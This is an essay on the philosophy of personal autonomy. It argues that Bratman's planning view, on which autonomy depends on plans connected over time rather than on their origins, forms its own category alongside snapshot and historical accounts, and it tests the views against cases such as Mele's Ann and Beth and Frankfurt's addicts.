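# Autonomy as coherence of plans over time: a position between snapshot and historical accounts

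## The dispute over autonomy and where plans enter it

A person is autonomous, or self-governing, when her own practical standpoint guides her thought and action. Her practical standpoint is where she stands on what to do, and it is made up of her concerns, plans and policies. The word "autonomy" has much the same sense in politics, where a region that demands autonomy demands to govern itself. Similarly, someone who claims autonomy over her career is telling other people that the decisions there are hers.

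The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes personal autonomy from moral autonomy and from freedom. Moral autonomy, a notion from Immanuel Kant, is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, whereas personal autonomy can concern any part of a life, moral or not. Freedom usually means the ability to act without obstacles, while autonomy concerns whether the desires and values behind an act are the person's own. A person can also be autonomous in some parts of life but not others. For example, a smoker who cannot stop may govern herself in everything except cigarettes.

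Autonomy is hard to define because people can apparently act intentionally without governing themselves. Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player places no value at all on injuring his opponent, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. If he swung the racquet, he would be acting intentionally and on his own desire, but it would be strange to say that he was governing himself. A theory of autonomy has to explain the difference between acting intentionally and governing oneself.

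If an army dictates to a country's president which laws to approve, an observer can easily tell which of the two holds power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that a single mind contains no such pair. *Planning Agency, Autonomous Agency* (2005), by the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman, adds a constraint based on how we ordinarily explain action. We cite a person's attitudes, saying for example that she worked on the chapter because of her plan to finish her book. Bratman wants to explain self-governance through such attitudes, without a miniature self that does the governing. His account therefore has to pick out certain attitudes, or some arrangement of them, and show why their guidance amounts to the person guiding herself.

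### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and many animals have those. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves someone to act. A "second-order volition" is wanting a particular desire to be one's will. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting it to be their will. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, but have no wish to take it.

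Frankfurt's everyday example is a man who wants to concentrate on his work and wants that desire to be what moves him. Suppose he would also like to read the football results. If he works because he wants to concentrate, he has the will he wants. If he reads the results instead, he still wants to concentrate, but he has acted on a desire he did not want to act on.

Frankfurt's two addicts are a starker version. One hates his craving and fights it, but always loses. Through a second-order volition he has sided with one of his desires against another (Frankfurt says he "identifies" with it), so he can coherently say that the craving moves him against his will. The other addict has the same craving, and perhaps the same urge to abstain, but does not care which wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton. A wanton may reason very well about how to get the drug, but he has no preference about which of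 his desires should move him, so when the craving wins, it does not defeat a desire he has sided with.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers have adopted his model as an account of autonomy. It is the standard example of a snapshot (or "time-slice") view, on which autonomy at a moment depends only on the person's psychology at that moment. To apply Frankfurt's test to the man at his desk, one needs to know only what he wants at ten past nine, what he wants to want, and which desire is moving him. His history is irrelevant, even if someone tampered with him the day before. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, Frankfurt imagines a man who is delighted with his addiction and whom somebody else deliberately turned into an addict. Frankfurt allows that both people may be fully responsible for the man's taking the drug.

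### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case, retold by Taylor Cyr in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, that makes this indifference to the past hard to accept. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy. Beth has thought critically about her values for years and is confident that long days in the office would destroy what is good about her life. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists, who trace Ann's productivity to her peculiar ranking of values. A team of brainwashers then instils the same ranking in Beth and erases whatever competes with it. Afterwards Beth stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done before.

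Beth passes Frankfurt's test that evening because she wants to be working, wants that desire to move her, and has none of her old values left to oppose it. Ann passes in the same way. Since the two are psychological twins in the relevant respects, any snapshot view on which Ann is autonomous implies that Beth is too. Many people resist that conclusion because Beth's values look like the dean's doing. One could look for a present defect in Beth, such as an inability to reflect critically on her new values. But Weimer (2009) notes in *Beyond History* that a brainwasher need not damage that ability. He could make the implanted values so central to his victim that she mostly uses them to judge the rest of her life and seldom scrutinizes them. Plenty of people with ordinary upbringings presumably treat their deepest values the same way.

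If nothing in the two women's present minds separates them, the difference in their autonomy must lie in the past. This reasoning supports the historical view, on which a person's autonomy depends partly on how her attitudes came about. Ann and Beth can have the same values tonight and still differ in autonomy, because Ann's developed in the ordinary way and the brainwashers implanted Beth's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates the role of history by contrasting weight with sunburn. An object's weight doesn't depend on how the object came to have it, but a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if another burn looks exactly the same.

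The case is not a proof, because one can accept the unwelcome verdict about Beth, as Frankfurt was willing to do. In 2002 he wrote of a person wholeheartedly behind his desire that "it really does not matter how he got that way". Mele (2025) quotes the passage in *Moral Responsibility* to oppose it.

Frankfurt's remark concerns moral responsibility, as do Cyr's retelling and much of the literature on manipulation. Nomy Arpaly observes that some authors treat autonomous actions and actions for which people are morally responsible as the same class. But according to the *Personal Autonomy* entry, someone who cannot tell right from wrong may still govern herself, and yet not deserve blame when she acts wrongly. So a condition on responsibility need not be a condition on autonomy. Cyr concludes that Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, though less so than Ann, because he thinks luck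 in one's character reduces one's control. This leaves open whether Beth was governing herself. The story still bears directly on autonomy. It goes back to Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), a book about self-control and personal autonomy, and Weimer treats psychological twins as the usual motive for a historical account of autonomy itself.

### Plans, sub-plans and policies

A good origin does not guarantee autonomy either. Weimer discusses at length another of Mele's characters, Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience directly. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of the desire at once, but finds that she cannot. Weimer accepts the historical view but takes Alice's case to show that it should require control over keeping an attitude as well as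 over acquiring it. If so, what happens after a person acquires an attitude also matters to autonomy, which raises the question of how much that later history could explain by itself.

Bratman came to those later episodes through a theory of intention. On his account, intentions are parts of plans, which people use to organise and coordinate their activity over time. Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* gives the example of Anna, who wakes up with a toothache and realises that she should probably see a dentist. If she decides to go on Thursday at ten, her decision settles a question, and on Thursday morning she can go without deliberating again. Settling questions is the first thing that Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, says prior plans do for people.

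Anna's plan is partial. She has decided to be at the dentist's but not how to get there, so she adds a sub-plan to order a taxi for half past nine. The plan also rules out some options. She cannot arrange to renew her driving licence across town at ten on Thursday unless she gives up one of the two appointments. In Bratman's terms, the demand of coherence requires her to settle on the means that her plans need, and the demand of consistency requires her not to make plans that she cannot carry out together. A third demand, stability, counts against dropping a plan that she has already made and begun to build on.

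Mere desires do not have to be consistent in this way. Bratman remarks that he could wish to be a millionaire and also wish not to put much time into earning money, and nothing would be wrong with him. But if he planned to make a million through years of hard work and also planned not to do the work, his thinking would be confused.

A policy is a general plan for recurring circumstances. If Anna resolves to have a dental check-up every spring, she has a policy, and next April's appointment will be one application of it. Some policies are about deliberation. Anna may know that she tends to talk herself out of appointments because she dreads the drill, and she may adopt a policy of giving that dread no weight in decisions about her teeth. Bratman calls this a self-governing policy, meaning a standing intention about how much weight to give a consideration or desire when deciding.

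Frankfurt's man at his desk could have such a policy too. Besides having a preference, at ten past nine, about which desire should win, he would have decided some time ago that work generally comes first after dinner. This matters because Watson objected to Frankfurt that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict adds contenders without giving any of them a special standing. Bratman agrees, according to the review of his collection *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and he looks to self-governing policies for the standing that higher-order desires lack.

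Bratman can use plans and policies to offer a third position, the planning view. On this view, autonomy depends on how a person's plans and policies connect over time, not on what first caused them. A snapshot of Ann in her office shows a woman who wants to be reading a manuscript. Her evening might also carry out a plan she made last week, follow a policy she has kept for years, and lead to the report she will send tomorrow. On the planning view, those connections count towards her autonomy whether she owes her devotion to philosophy to a parent, a teacher or an accident. Beth's evening has no such links to her plans from before the brainwashing, so someone who holds the planning view can question her autonomy without appealing to the dean's role. That objection is harder to make once her new plans have had months to become connected. The planning view does not fit the usual labels well.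 The *Personal Autonomy* entry places Bratman among philosophers for whom the origin of a person's attitudes is irrelevant, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on compatibilism attributes a historical thesis to him because he explains a person's present intentions partly through their relations to her past activities.

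## Which times count and whether origins count

The two encyclopedia entries disagree about Bratman because philosophers use "historical" in two ways. Some call a view historical only if it makes a person's autonomy depend on how she first acquired her attitudes. Others use the word for any view on which the past matters at all. Suppose Anna decides on Monday to see the dentist and goes on Thursday because of that decision. If Monday's decision is part of what makes her self-governing on Thursday, the past matters, though it may make no difference whether she decided because of a toothache or because her mother nagged her.

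We can therefore ask two questions about any theory of autonomy. Does the origin of a person's attitudes matter? And, leaving origins aside, do the relevant facts all lie at one moment or across a span of time? The second question has to exclude origins because they lie in the past, so every view on which they matter would otherwise automatically count as a view about a span.

### The missing category

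The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on compatibilism treats the two questions as one. (Compatibilism is the position that people can be free and responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do.) The supplement calls a theory "internalist" if it makes a person's freedom and responsibility depend only on her psychology, not on how she acquired it. It concludes that "Internalist theories are thus current time-slice theories." This does not follow, because a theory could give no weight to how Anna acquired her plan and still require her to have kept it since Monday.

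Since the supplement has only two categories, it groups Bratman with the externalists, whose theories it calls historical. It does this because he describes relations between present intentions, past activities and future commitments. The label fits badly, partly because future commitments are not history. Also, the supplement's examples of external history are the education and socialisation that shape someone's values, whereas Bratman's relations hold among one person's own plans and actions.

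The supplement also objects that a manipulator could program a series of connected plans into someone at birth, and so "load in" everything Bratman requires. That seems right, but it counts against classifying him as a historical theorist in the sense that concerns origins. If he required that nobody had tampered with the source of a person's plans, a manipulator could not meet that requirement by programming them.

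McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, uses "nonhistorical", "snapshot" and "current timeslice" as names for the same properties. Weight is one such property, but being a sunburn is not. The planning view is historical if "historical" means dependent on facts about the past, since Monday's decision is a fact about Anna's past, but it is ahistorical if "historical" means dependent on origins. Each of the two encyclopedia entries is therefore right about Bratman on its own definition.

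Even under the first definition, "nonhistorical" and "snapshot" are not equivalent. Whether tonight's cigarette is the last one someone ever smokes depends on what she does later, so neither a snapshot of tonight nor her past can determine it.

The contrast between snapshot and historical accounts goes back to a debate about property. In *Distributive Justice*, Nozick (1974) calls a theory of justice historical if it makes the justice of a distribution depend on how it came about. On a "current time-slice" principle, justice depends only on who has what now. If I have ten and you have five, that is exactly as just as if you had ten and I had five. Nozick thinks most people reject the view that only current holdings matter. When we judge whether it is fair that some people are in prison, for example, we ask what they did.

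Nozick then says that "current time-slice" is too narrow a label for the principles he opposes. An egalitarian might look at several years together and give someone more now because he had less earlier, without asking how anybody got what they had. Nozick counts this principle as unhistorical too, and renames the whole group "end-result" principles. So in 1974 he had already described the combination that the supplement leaves out, which considers a span of time but not origins. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, says that Nozick's distinction looks simple at first, but that by the end of the discussion there are at least three categories, perhaps four, which are hard to keep separate.

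Nozick's egalitarian is only a partial model for the planning view. She needs the totals for each year but does not care whether this year's money was saved from last year's. The planning view requires more than matching snapshots, because Anna's intention on Thursday has to be the one she formed on Monday and has held since.

### Where the theories belong

Frankfurt's theory is the standard snapshot view, and Laura Ekstrom's theory of autonomy is also a snapshot view. As Matheson describes her theory in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility* (2018), a person acts autonomously if the preference behind her action and her other preferences at the time are consistent and support one another. Matheson's own theory also appeals to coherence and concerns only the present.

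Other philosophers test both a person's present state and its origin. Mele sets a negative condition under which, roughly, a person is not responsible for an act that comes from values she cannot shed if someone instilled them in ways that bypassed her ability to assess them. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Responsibility and History*, require that an action come from the agent's own "reasons-responsive mechanism", for example a process of deliberation that would respond to good reasons. The mechanism's responsiveness depends on her dispositions at roughly the time of the action, but her history helps to make the mechanism hers. At some earlier time she must have come to see herself as a fair target of praise and blame, on appropriate evidence and not through brainwashing. This condition concerns the origin of her beliefs about herself, not the origin of the mechanism, which already exists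 when she takes ownership of it.

John Christman's theory of autonomy is a less obvious member of this group. On his account, a desire or trait is authentically mine if I would not feel deeply alienated from it when I reflected on how I came to have it. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, illustrates this with Hanna and Peter, who are both fiercely competitive. Peter would feel alienated from the trait if he considered where it came from, and Hanna would not, so only Hanna is autonomous with respect to it. Origins matter here, but as Baumann reads Christman, the verdict always concerns one trait at one time, and a person's autonomy over a longer period is the sum of such verdicts. (Christman has since told Baumann that he wants to treat autonomy as essentially extended in time.)

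Baumann wants to assess a person's whole way of living. Suppose Peter moves to a city where people admire competitiveness, and his alienation from his own competitiveness simply fades. On Christman's account, he was not autonomous with respect to this trait before, and now he is. Baumann objects that we need to know whether the change came about because Peter explored a new side of himself or because he just gave in to his surroundings. This question concerns both a stretch of Peter's life and the source of his new attitude. Weimer also combines the two by requiring control over both acquiring and keeping an attitude.

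Of these theories, only Bratman's concerns a span of time but gives no weight to where the plans came from. The table classifies all of them, though the works by Frankfurt, Mele, Matheson, and Fischer and Ravizza discussed here are about moral responsibility.

| | Origins do not matter | Origins matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant facts lie at one moment** | Frankfurt, Ekstrom, Matheson | Mele, Christman, Fischer and Ravizza |
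| **Relevant facts lie across a span** | Bratman | Weimer, Baumann |

### Three pairs of people

Clara and Dora each sit down on Tuesday evening to practise the cello. They have the same desires, both intend to play in a concert in June, and neither remembers when she decided to. Clara decided in January and has practised every Tuesday since. Dora has adopted the plan and dropped it four times, most recently this morning, and adopted it again an hour ago. Both got the idea in an ordinary way, from a friend.

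On a snapshot view the two women are equally autonomous this evening, because their present states are the same. A view about origins gives the same result, since nothing was wrong with how either of them acquired her intention. Only the planning view distinguishes them, because Clara is carrying out a plan that has organised her week for months, while Dora made hers an hour ago.

Emil and Felix both decide at twenty to become doctors, having had no earlier career plans. Emil decides after long talks with his aunt, and Felix decides because a hypnotist has secretly implanted the ambition. Over the next fifteen years they make the same plans, fill them in with the same sub-plans, and reconsider them at the same points. Mele's condition distinguishes between the two men, at least if Felix cannot shed the ambition, because the hypnotist bypassed Felix's judgment. On the planning view they are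 equally autonomous over those fifteen years. A snapshot view also treats them alike, so cases like this one don't show how the planning view differs from a snapshot view.

Suppose Grete decided last autumn to write a history of her village and intends to finish it next year. At noon today, an exact duplicate of her comes into existence by accident, with apparent memories of last autumn. Grete and her duplicate have the same thoughts about the past and the future, so a snapshot view counts them as equally autonomous. The planning view does not, because the duplicate made no decision last autumn and has no earlier plan to continue. The difference should shrink over the following weeks as the duplicate makes plans of her own and sticks to them.

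Historical views disagree about the duplicate, and McKenna's distinction between positive and negative versions explains why. On a positive version, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, a responsible person needs a certain kind of past, and the duplicate has none. On a negative version, such as Mele's, she only needs to lack a certain kind of past. She plausibly meets this condition, since she had no earlier ability to assess her values that anyone could have bypassed.

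### Apparent pasts

The case of Grete's duplicate is also the clearest way to tell the planning view from Matheson's theory, which sounds very similar. Matheson holds that a person owns a mental state in the sense responsibility requires if and only if the state is part of a coherent set of psychological states or partly grounded in one. By coherence he means that a person's beliefs, memories, desires, values and plans fit together in a way that would make sense as a story. They need not be consistent. Someone who is torn about giving to charity can be responsible whether she gives or not, so he thinks Ekstrom's kind of coherence would be too strict for responsibility.

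Matheson imagines an ideal narrator who knows everything in a person's mind. The narrator has to explain why she did what she did, why that makes sense for someone like her, how she thinks she became such a person, and where the act fits into her plans. If the story is intelligible enough, the act came from a coherent psychology. Matheson contrasts this with Larry, who robs a bank because a stage hypnotist has implanted a few mental states in him. Larry wants to rob the bank and wants to want to, so he passes Frankfurt's test. But the robbery doesn't fit with any of his memories, and none of his plans follow from it, so the narrator has almost nothing to explain it with.

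A story of this kind runs from the past into the future, as a plan does, but the narrator uses the person's memories, which can be false, rather than her actual past. Matheson compares this to a cake, which normally has to be mixed and baked but would still be a cake if a god made it appear instantly. In the same way, Grete's duplicate can own what she does at noon. The planning view, by contrast, requires her to have actually made a decision, and seeming to remember one isn't enough.

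The two theories can also diverge the other way. If Clara has permanently lost her memory of January, the narrator cannot mention her decision. But the plan she made then may still get her to the cello on Tuesdays.

### Persisting plans and first causes

Clara's decision in January is one of the causes of her intention tonight. If that matters to her autonomy, then so does part of how tonight's intention came about. A critic could say that the planning view is therefore a historical view whose defenders trace causes only as far back as suits them.

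The defender can reply by separating what connects a person's plans from what started them. If only the cause of someone's earliest plan over a certain span were different, then on the planning view her autonomy over that span would be the same, as with Emil and Felix. But if the earliest plan stayed the same and the connections between her plans changed, she could lose that autonomy. If Clara's plan vanished every night and a neighbour used a machine to put an identical one into her head every morning, a snapshot taken on any evening would look the same as before. But yesterday's plan would have no connection to today's, and on the planning view Clara would no longer be governing herself from week to week.

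An earlier decision can also control a later act without being connected to it in the right way. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can safely hear the sirens. When they sing, his earlier plan keeps him there through the ropes, not through his thinking at that moment. McKenna uses Ulysses to illustrate derivative freedom, which a later act gets from an earlier free choice. He argues that every theorist needs this much history. If two equally drunk drivers crash, and one chose to drink while the other was force-fed tequila, only the first is responsible for his crash. On the planning view, the earlier plan must do more than this by continuing to guide the person's own thought and action.

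Whether something counts as a connection or an origin depends on the span of time one chooses. If Anna made Monday's appointment because of a policy she adopted five years ago, the policy is the origin of her decision when we consider only this week, but a connection when we consider all five years. This is awkward but probably harmless. If we go back far enough, we reach plans that did not grow out of earlier ones. These need not all date from childhood, since a person can take up something new at fifty. For each of these plans, the defender ignores how she came to adopt it and asks how it fits with her other plans afterwards.

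It is harder to explain why the neighbour's machine should matter when the hypnotist does not. The defender's best answer is that we ask what sustains a plan to find out whether the person's own earlier standpoint is guiding her. Felix had no standpoint on careers before he was twenty, so the hypnotist had no earlier guidance to interrupt. If Felix had already been training as a carpenter, the hypnotist would have broken a connection within the span, and that break would count on the planning view.

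Nozick's theory of property suggests why this answer may not satisfy everyone. On that theory, I am entitled to a painting only if its first owner acquired it justly and every later transfer was just. Nozick compares the transfers to the steps of a logical deduction, which preserve truth if the premises are true. Someone who checked every transfer but not the first acquisition would have to approve of a stolen painting after a single honest sale. If a person's plans get their authority from the first plan, as later owners get their title from the first owner, the planning view is wrong about Felix in the same way. A defender of the view has to hold that plans get their authority from how they work together to organise a life, rather than from the first plan.

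An argument from Cyr gives the defender some indirect support. Everyone's character is at first entirely a matter of luck, so if anyone is ever responsible for anything, some people are responsible despite that luck. Cyr sees no relevant difference between a child who has just become capable of responsibility and a person whose values a manipulator has just replaced. Mele replies that the child already had some control over his values, since he could learn from the consequences of his actions. Cyr answers that this control fell short of what responsibility requires, so it makes no relevant difference. If Cyr is right, getting one's values through manipulation does not by itself rule out responsibility, and it would be surprising if it ruled out autonomy.

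The critic might still insist that Clara's decision in January only causes her present state, and that her autonomy this evening consists in that state alone. An argument of Baumann's about the social side of autonomy casts doubt on this distinction between what causes autonomy and what constitutes it. Christman treats a person's social surroundings as causes of her autonomy. On his view, a good education helps her develop the capacity for reflection, but her autonomy consists in her own capacities and psychological states. Marina Oshana holds that being autonomous partly consists in having a social position from which one can control one's own life.

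Baumann argues that both philosophers ask what makes a person autonomous at a given time and then add up the times, and that the distinction between causal and constitutive conditions has this assumption built in. He imagines someone who loses her job and with it the resources that Oshana's account requires. On that account, she immediately stops being autonomous. But she may respond with great ingenuity and eventually support herself again. Baumann thinks this shows a high degree of autonomy, which we can see only by following her over time. He adds that friendship and trust do not exist at single instants either.

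If autonomy belongs to a stretch of someone's life, an earlier event can be part of that stretch and also cause a later part of it. In a relay race, for example, the first leg is part of the race and also determines when the second runner starts. The coach's choice of the team is a cause too, but it isn't part of the race. Similarly, Clara's decision in January is part of the stretch, while her friend's suggestion is only a cause of it.

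This explains how a connection can be causal without being merely an origin. It does not show that autonomy belongs to stretches of life. To support that claim, Baumann relies on our reactions to his examples. He also objected to Bratman's account at a workshop in 2007, saying that it would make people who are "caught up in themselves" models of autonomy. Bratman replied that Baumann was talking about thoughtfulness rather than autonomy.

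The distinction between connections and origins therefore seems clear enough to use, though it depends on the span of time considered. That doesn't settle whether it marks the limit of what matters to autonomy, and people who think Felix is less autonomous than Emil will say it does not.

### History as a matter of degree

Cyr's own theory, which he calls history-sensitive structuralism, offers a compromise. A person's psychological structure at the time of an action settles whether she is responsible for it, and her history affects only how responsible she is. Responsibility requires a minimum of control, and having more than the minimum makes a person more responsible. People gain control over the years by reflecting on their values and reshaping or endorsing them, which makes their characters less a matter of luck. Cyr gives the example of a despicable man who acquires good values in a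 sudden religious conversion. He may be responsible for his first good deed, but much less so than someone who had worked to become that kind of person.

Cyr's theory therefore doesn't fit into any one cell of the table. Under it, whether someone is responsible depends on a single moment, but how responsible she is depends on where her values came from and what she has done with them since.

Cyr's theory and the planning view both imply that a brainwashed person's position can improve with time. Cyr counts this as an advantage over Mele, who describes Beth embracing her new values after a year but does not give a full account of when or how she becomes responsible for acting on them. On Cyr's theory, Beth is responsible from the first evening and becomes more responsible as she gains control over her values.

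On the planning view, her position improves instead because her plans become connected. Suppose the convert spends ten years building a hospital, with budgets and schedules that depend on one another, but never examines or reshapes the values that made him start. On the planning view he could be governing himself to a high degree by the end, but by Cyr's standard he would have made little progress, since his values would still be largely a matter of luck.

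## How standing policies gain authority over a person's choices

Connected plans do not guarantee autonomy, because people can plan carefully for things they wish they didn't want. Hinchman (2016), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, imagines an unwilling addict who takes complicated steps to get his next drugs. Suppose he decides on Monday to meet a dealer on Thursday. He then organises his week around the meeting, just as Anna organises hers around seeing the dentist. Hinchman thinks such plans can be rationally stable even if the resulting actions are not fully the addict's own.

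The planning view therefore has to explain which attitudes have agential authority, that is, which count as the person's own position and not merely as forces within her. Bratman developed his explanation in papers from 2000 to 2007, most of them collected in *Structures of Agency*. These papers mainly concern self-governance at a particular time, such as whether the addict is governing himself on Thursday afternoon.

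### From desires to policies

Watson's complaint that higher-order desires are just more competing desires leads to a regress. Suppose Ines wants revenge on a colleague who took the credit for her work, and she also wants not to act on that desire. If the second desire represents her position only because she wants to have it, then this third desire needs a fourth to explain its authority, and so on. *Segmented Agency* (Millgram, 2013) describes the temptation to stop the regress by saying that the agent herself picks one of the desires. That would bring back the miniature self that Bratman wants to avoid.

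In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason*, Bratman (1996) proposed that to identify with a desire is fundamentally to decide to treat it as a reason and then to treat it as one. Ines can decide not to treat getting even as a reason when she works out what to say at Friday's meeting. Her decision settles how she will reason, rather than just adding weight to one side of a conflict between her desires.

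A decision about one meeting shows little about where Ines stands in general, though. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (Bratman 2000) identifies three core features of human agency: people reflect on their motives, form plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as lasting through activities that take time. A self-governing policy involves all three. If Ines has a policy of giving revenge no weight at work, she has taken a position on one of her own desires in advance, for meetings that may be years away.

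Besides excluding a desire, such policies can set how much it counts and when. Millgram compares them to the rules of a hiring committee that gives a candidate's research area a great deal of weight, uses affirmative action only to break ties, and ignores rank altogether. Bratman also uses them to explain valuing. Roughly, someone values a thing if she wants it and has a policy of treating that desire as a justification when she deliberates. Her beliefs about what is good often don't determine how much weight to give, for example, her work and her garden, and a policy can settle that.

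Bratman wants Ines's policy to exclude two ways of reasoning. She might think, "I want revenge, and exposing him would get it for me." Or she might think, "He has it coming," without considering her desire. The policy may not exclude the second, because that thought is about the colleague and not about what Ines wants. The obvious fix is to make the policy about revenge itself as well as the desire for it.

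Bratman adds further conditions, which Millgram collects. The policy must actually shape Ines's reasoning, and its content must match what it does. Someone whose policy is never to write before he has sharpened his pencils, made tea and read all the literature may really be using it to avoid writing. The policy must also support its own operation. Ines's policy is partly to let that same policy guide her, so she does not need another policy to support it. Finally, she must not hold it merely because having it is useful, as she might if somebody paid her to.

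Millgram thinks the last condition causes trouble. If policies settle what a person's values leave open, she often adopts one because she needs some policy, so she seems to hold it for its usefulness. He compares her to professors at universities whose honour codes require them to pretend that students do not cheat. A professor may let this policy control everything he infers about an essay without it being his view, because he remains sure that the student copied the essay. The comparison is strongest when a policy conflicts with what the person already believes. Someone who sees no reason to favour either her work or her garden, and settles on a weighting, has no contrary belief to suppress.

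### The argument from identity over time

These conditions describe a policy that controls a person's reasoning, but they do not yet explain why its control should count as hers. Bratman's explanation relies on a theory of what makes someone the same person from one year to the next. John Locke thought that if a woman remembers breaking her arm on the ice, her memory makes her the same person who broke it. Philosophers in his tradition now include other psychological ties, such as the one between an intention and the later act that carries it out.

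Beliefs and desires can last for decades, but Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, thinks plans tie a life together in a further way because they normally refer to one another, at least implicitly. On Monday, Anna intends that her continuing intention will lead her to go to the dentist on Thursday. On Thursday, she goes as a way of following through on Monday's decision. Her belief that Paris is the capital of France may have lasted since childhood, but today's belief is about Paris, not about the belief she had at seven.

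Self-governing policies create such ties over longer periods and across more of a person's life because they regulate her other plans. On Friday Ines sticks to the facts about the project because of a plan she made on Wednesday, and she made that plan because of a years-old policy about what counts in her deliberation. Millgram calls these policies a "cross-temporal spine". Bratman concludes that they help make her the particular person who persists through those years. Since they also function to admit some desires into her deliberation and keep others out, he thinks their exclusion of revenge counts as Ines's own.

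The argument needs both parts. A memory of being humiliated at school may connect Ines to her past more firmly than any policy does, but it has no authority over what she should do on Friday, because remembering is not a way of deciding what counts. A passing resolution might exclude revenge this afternoon but have no larger place in her life.

The weakest part is probably the theory of identity. Franklin (2016), in *Bratman on Identity over Time and Identification at a Time*, calls it precarious to base one controversial theory on another, though he accepts the Lockean theory for the sake of argument. Brent (2018), in a review of *Rational and Social Agency*, a collection of essays about Bratman, reads him as holding that a person simply is a system of mental states with the right connections. According to Franklin, Bratman denies trying to reduce persons to their mental states. Brent suggests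 that a person could instead be a physical object that has mental states and lasts through changes in them. In that case, Ines would still be the same person if she lost every policy she had, and her policies would not help to make her so.

Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, doubts that a person's identity over time explains why their earlier and later selves share a practical standpoint. He argues that continuity alone cannot make them share one, and that the more integrated kind of identity this requires arises together with the shared standpoint, so it cannot be the basis for it.

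A defender could give up the claim about identity and keep the claim about organisation. Even if Ines is an animal whose survival has nothing to do with her policies, they still coordinate her plans and determine which desires can influence those plans. Hinchman similarly separates the question of whether the same person lasts through an action from the question of whether the action holds together as a single exercise of self-governance, and he thinks a theory of self-governance over time should start from the second. But organisation alone seems less closely tied to authority, since a good secretary can organise an executive's week without deciding what the executive stands for.

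### Satisfaction and ideals

Suppose Ines also has a policy, learned from her father, of never letting an insult pass. It may be as old as her policy against revenge and may have shaped as many of her plans, so we cannot tell which policy represents her by how long each has guided her life. Bratman therefore requires that a person be "satisfied" with a policy, meaning, roughly, that none of her other self-governing policies conflicts with it.

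Satisfaction in this sense is only an absence of conflict, not a pleasant feeling or a further act of approval, so it does not restart the regress. The idea comes from Frankfurt, who described satisfaction as an absence of restlessness or resistance. Bratman's version is easier to meet, because only a conflicting policy rules it out. If Ines had dropped her father's policy, she could lie awake furious with her colleague and still be satisfied with her policy against revenge.

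Bratman extended the account to what he calls quasi-policies, such as an ideal of citizenship. Someone with this ideal gives weight to her desire to vote and discounts her desire to avoid jury service, much as she would if she had a policy about each. But an ideal need not include an intention to do anything in particular, so acting against it is not strongly inconsistent in the way that acting against one's own policy is. Bratman thinks ideals can still have authority because of their special relation to a person's life over time.

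As Franklin summarizes the resulting proposal, a person determines her own decision if and only if a desire causes the decision and she has, and is satisfied with, a self-governing policy or quasi-policy of treating that desire as a reason in the reasoning that moves her.

### Does the policy need an actual past?

On this proposal, the authority of Ines's policy comes from what such policies do over time. The account still looks like a snapshot view, because she currently has the policy, it guides her, and nothing conflicts with it. It is a snapshot view if her policy only has to be the kind of state that does this over time, but not if the policy must already have done it.

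A new smoke alarm is already a smoke alarm because of what it would do in a fire. If a policy's authority depends only on its function in this sense, then Ines's policy has full authority on the evening she adopts it. So does the policy of Grete's duplicate, the exact copy who came into existence at noon. The duplicate would govern herself at noon as fully as Grete does, and the two would differ only in self-governance over time. Bratman's account of self-governance at a time would then be a snapshot view, and only his account of self-governance over time would require an actual past.

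If the connections must actually have occurred, the duplicate's policy has no authority at noon. This requirement distinguishes Bratman's view from the snapshot view, but it also creates a problem in the case of ordinary people who change. Someone who resolves tonight to stop taking revenge, and holds her tongue an hour later, would not yet be governing herself through her new policy. One could reply that the policy gets its authority from older commitments, for example if she adopted it because she has long wanted to be fair, but this works only when she has such a commitment. Requiring connections to the future is even harder to defend. If she dies in her sleep, her policy will never guide another decision, but that hardly seems to affect whether she governed herself this evening.

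Bratman's later work fits the functional reading better. He describes self-governance at a time, or during a short interval, as guidance by a standpoint coherent enough to make clear where the person stands. He allows that someone who abandons one plan for a rival can govern himself both before and after the switch, even though the switch breaks the connection between the plans. So self-governance at a time does not depend on that connection.

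He also quotes Sydney Shoemaker's remark that the continuity in Lockean theories of identity is just the functions of mental states "playing out over time". This helps to explain the confusion, because a policy's function and its actual connections usually go together. A policy that works normally will produce the connections if the person lives long enough. The two separate only when the person is a duplicate or dies suddenly.

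### Franklin's two constraints

Franklin argues that Bratman's theory cannot meet two requirements at once. The "scope constraint" requires that whenever a person determines her own action, she is identified with some attitude, though not necessarily the same one each time. In Bratman's terms, that attitude has agential authority. The "alienation constraint" excludes attitudes from which she is alienated.

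Franklin uses an unwilling addict to test the argument from identity. The addict's desire to inhale cocaine is linked to other desires, beliefs and intentions, and desires by their nature tend to bring about action. Franklin admits that some desires create no psychological ties, such as wanting it to rain tomorrow, which is about the weather and not about anything in one's mind. But he thinks the addict's craving does create such ties, even though the addict is alienated from it. So creating ties over time cannot be enough for authority.

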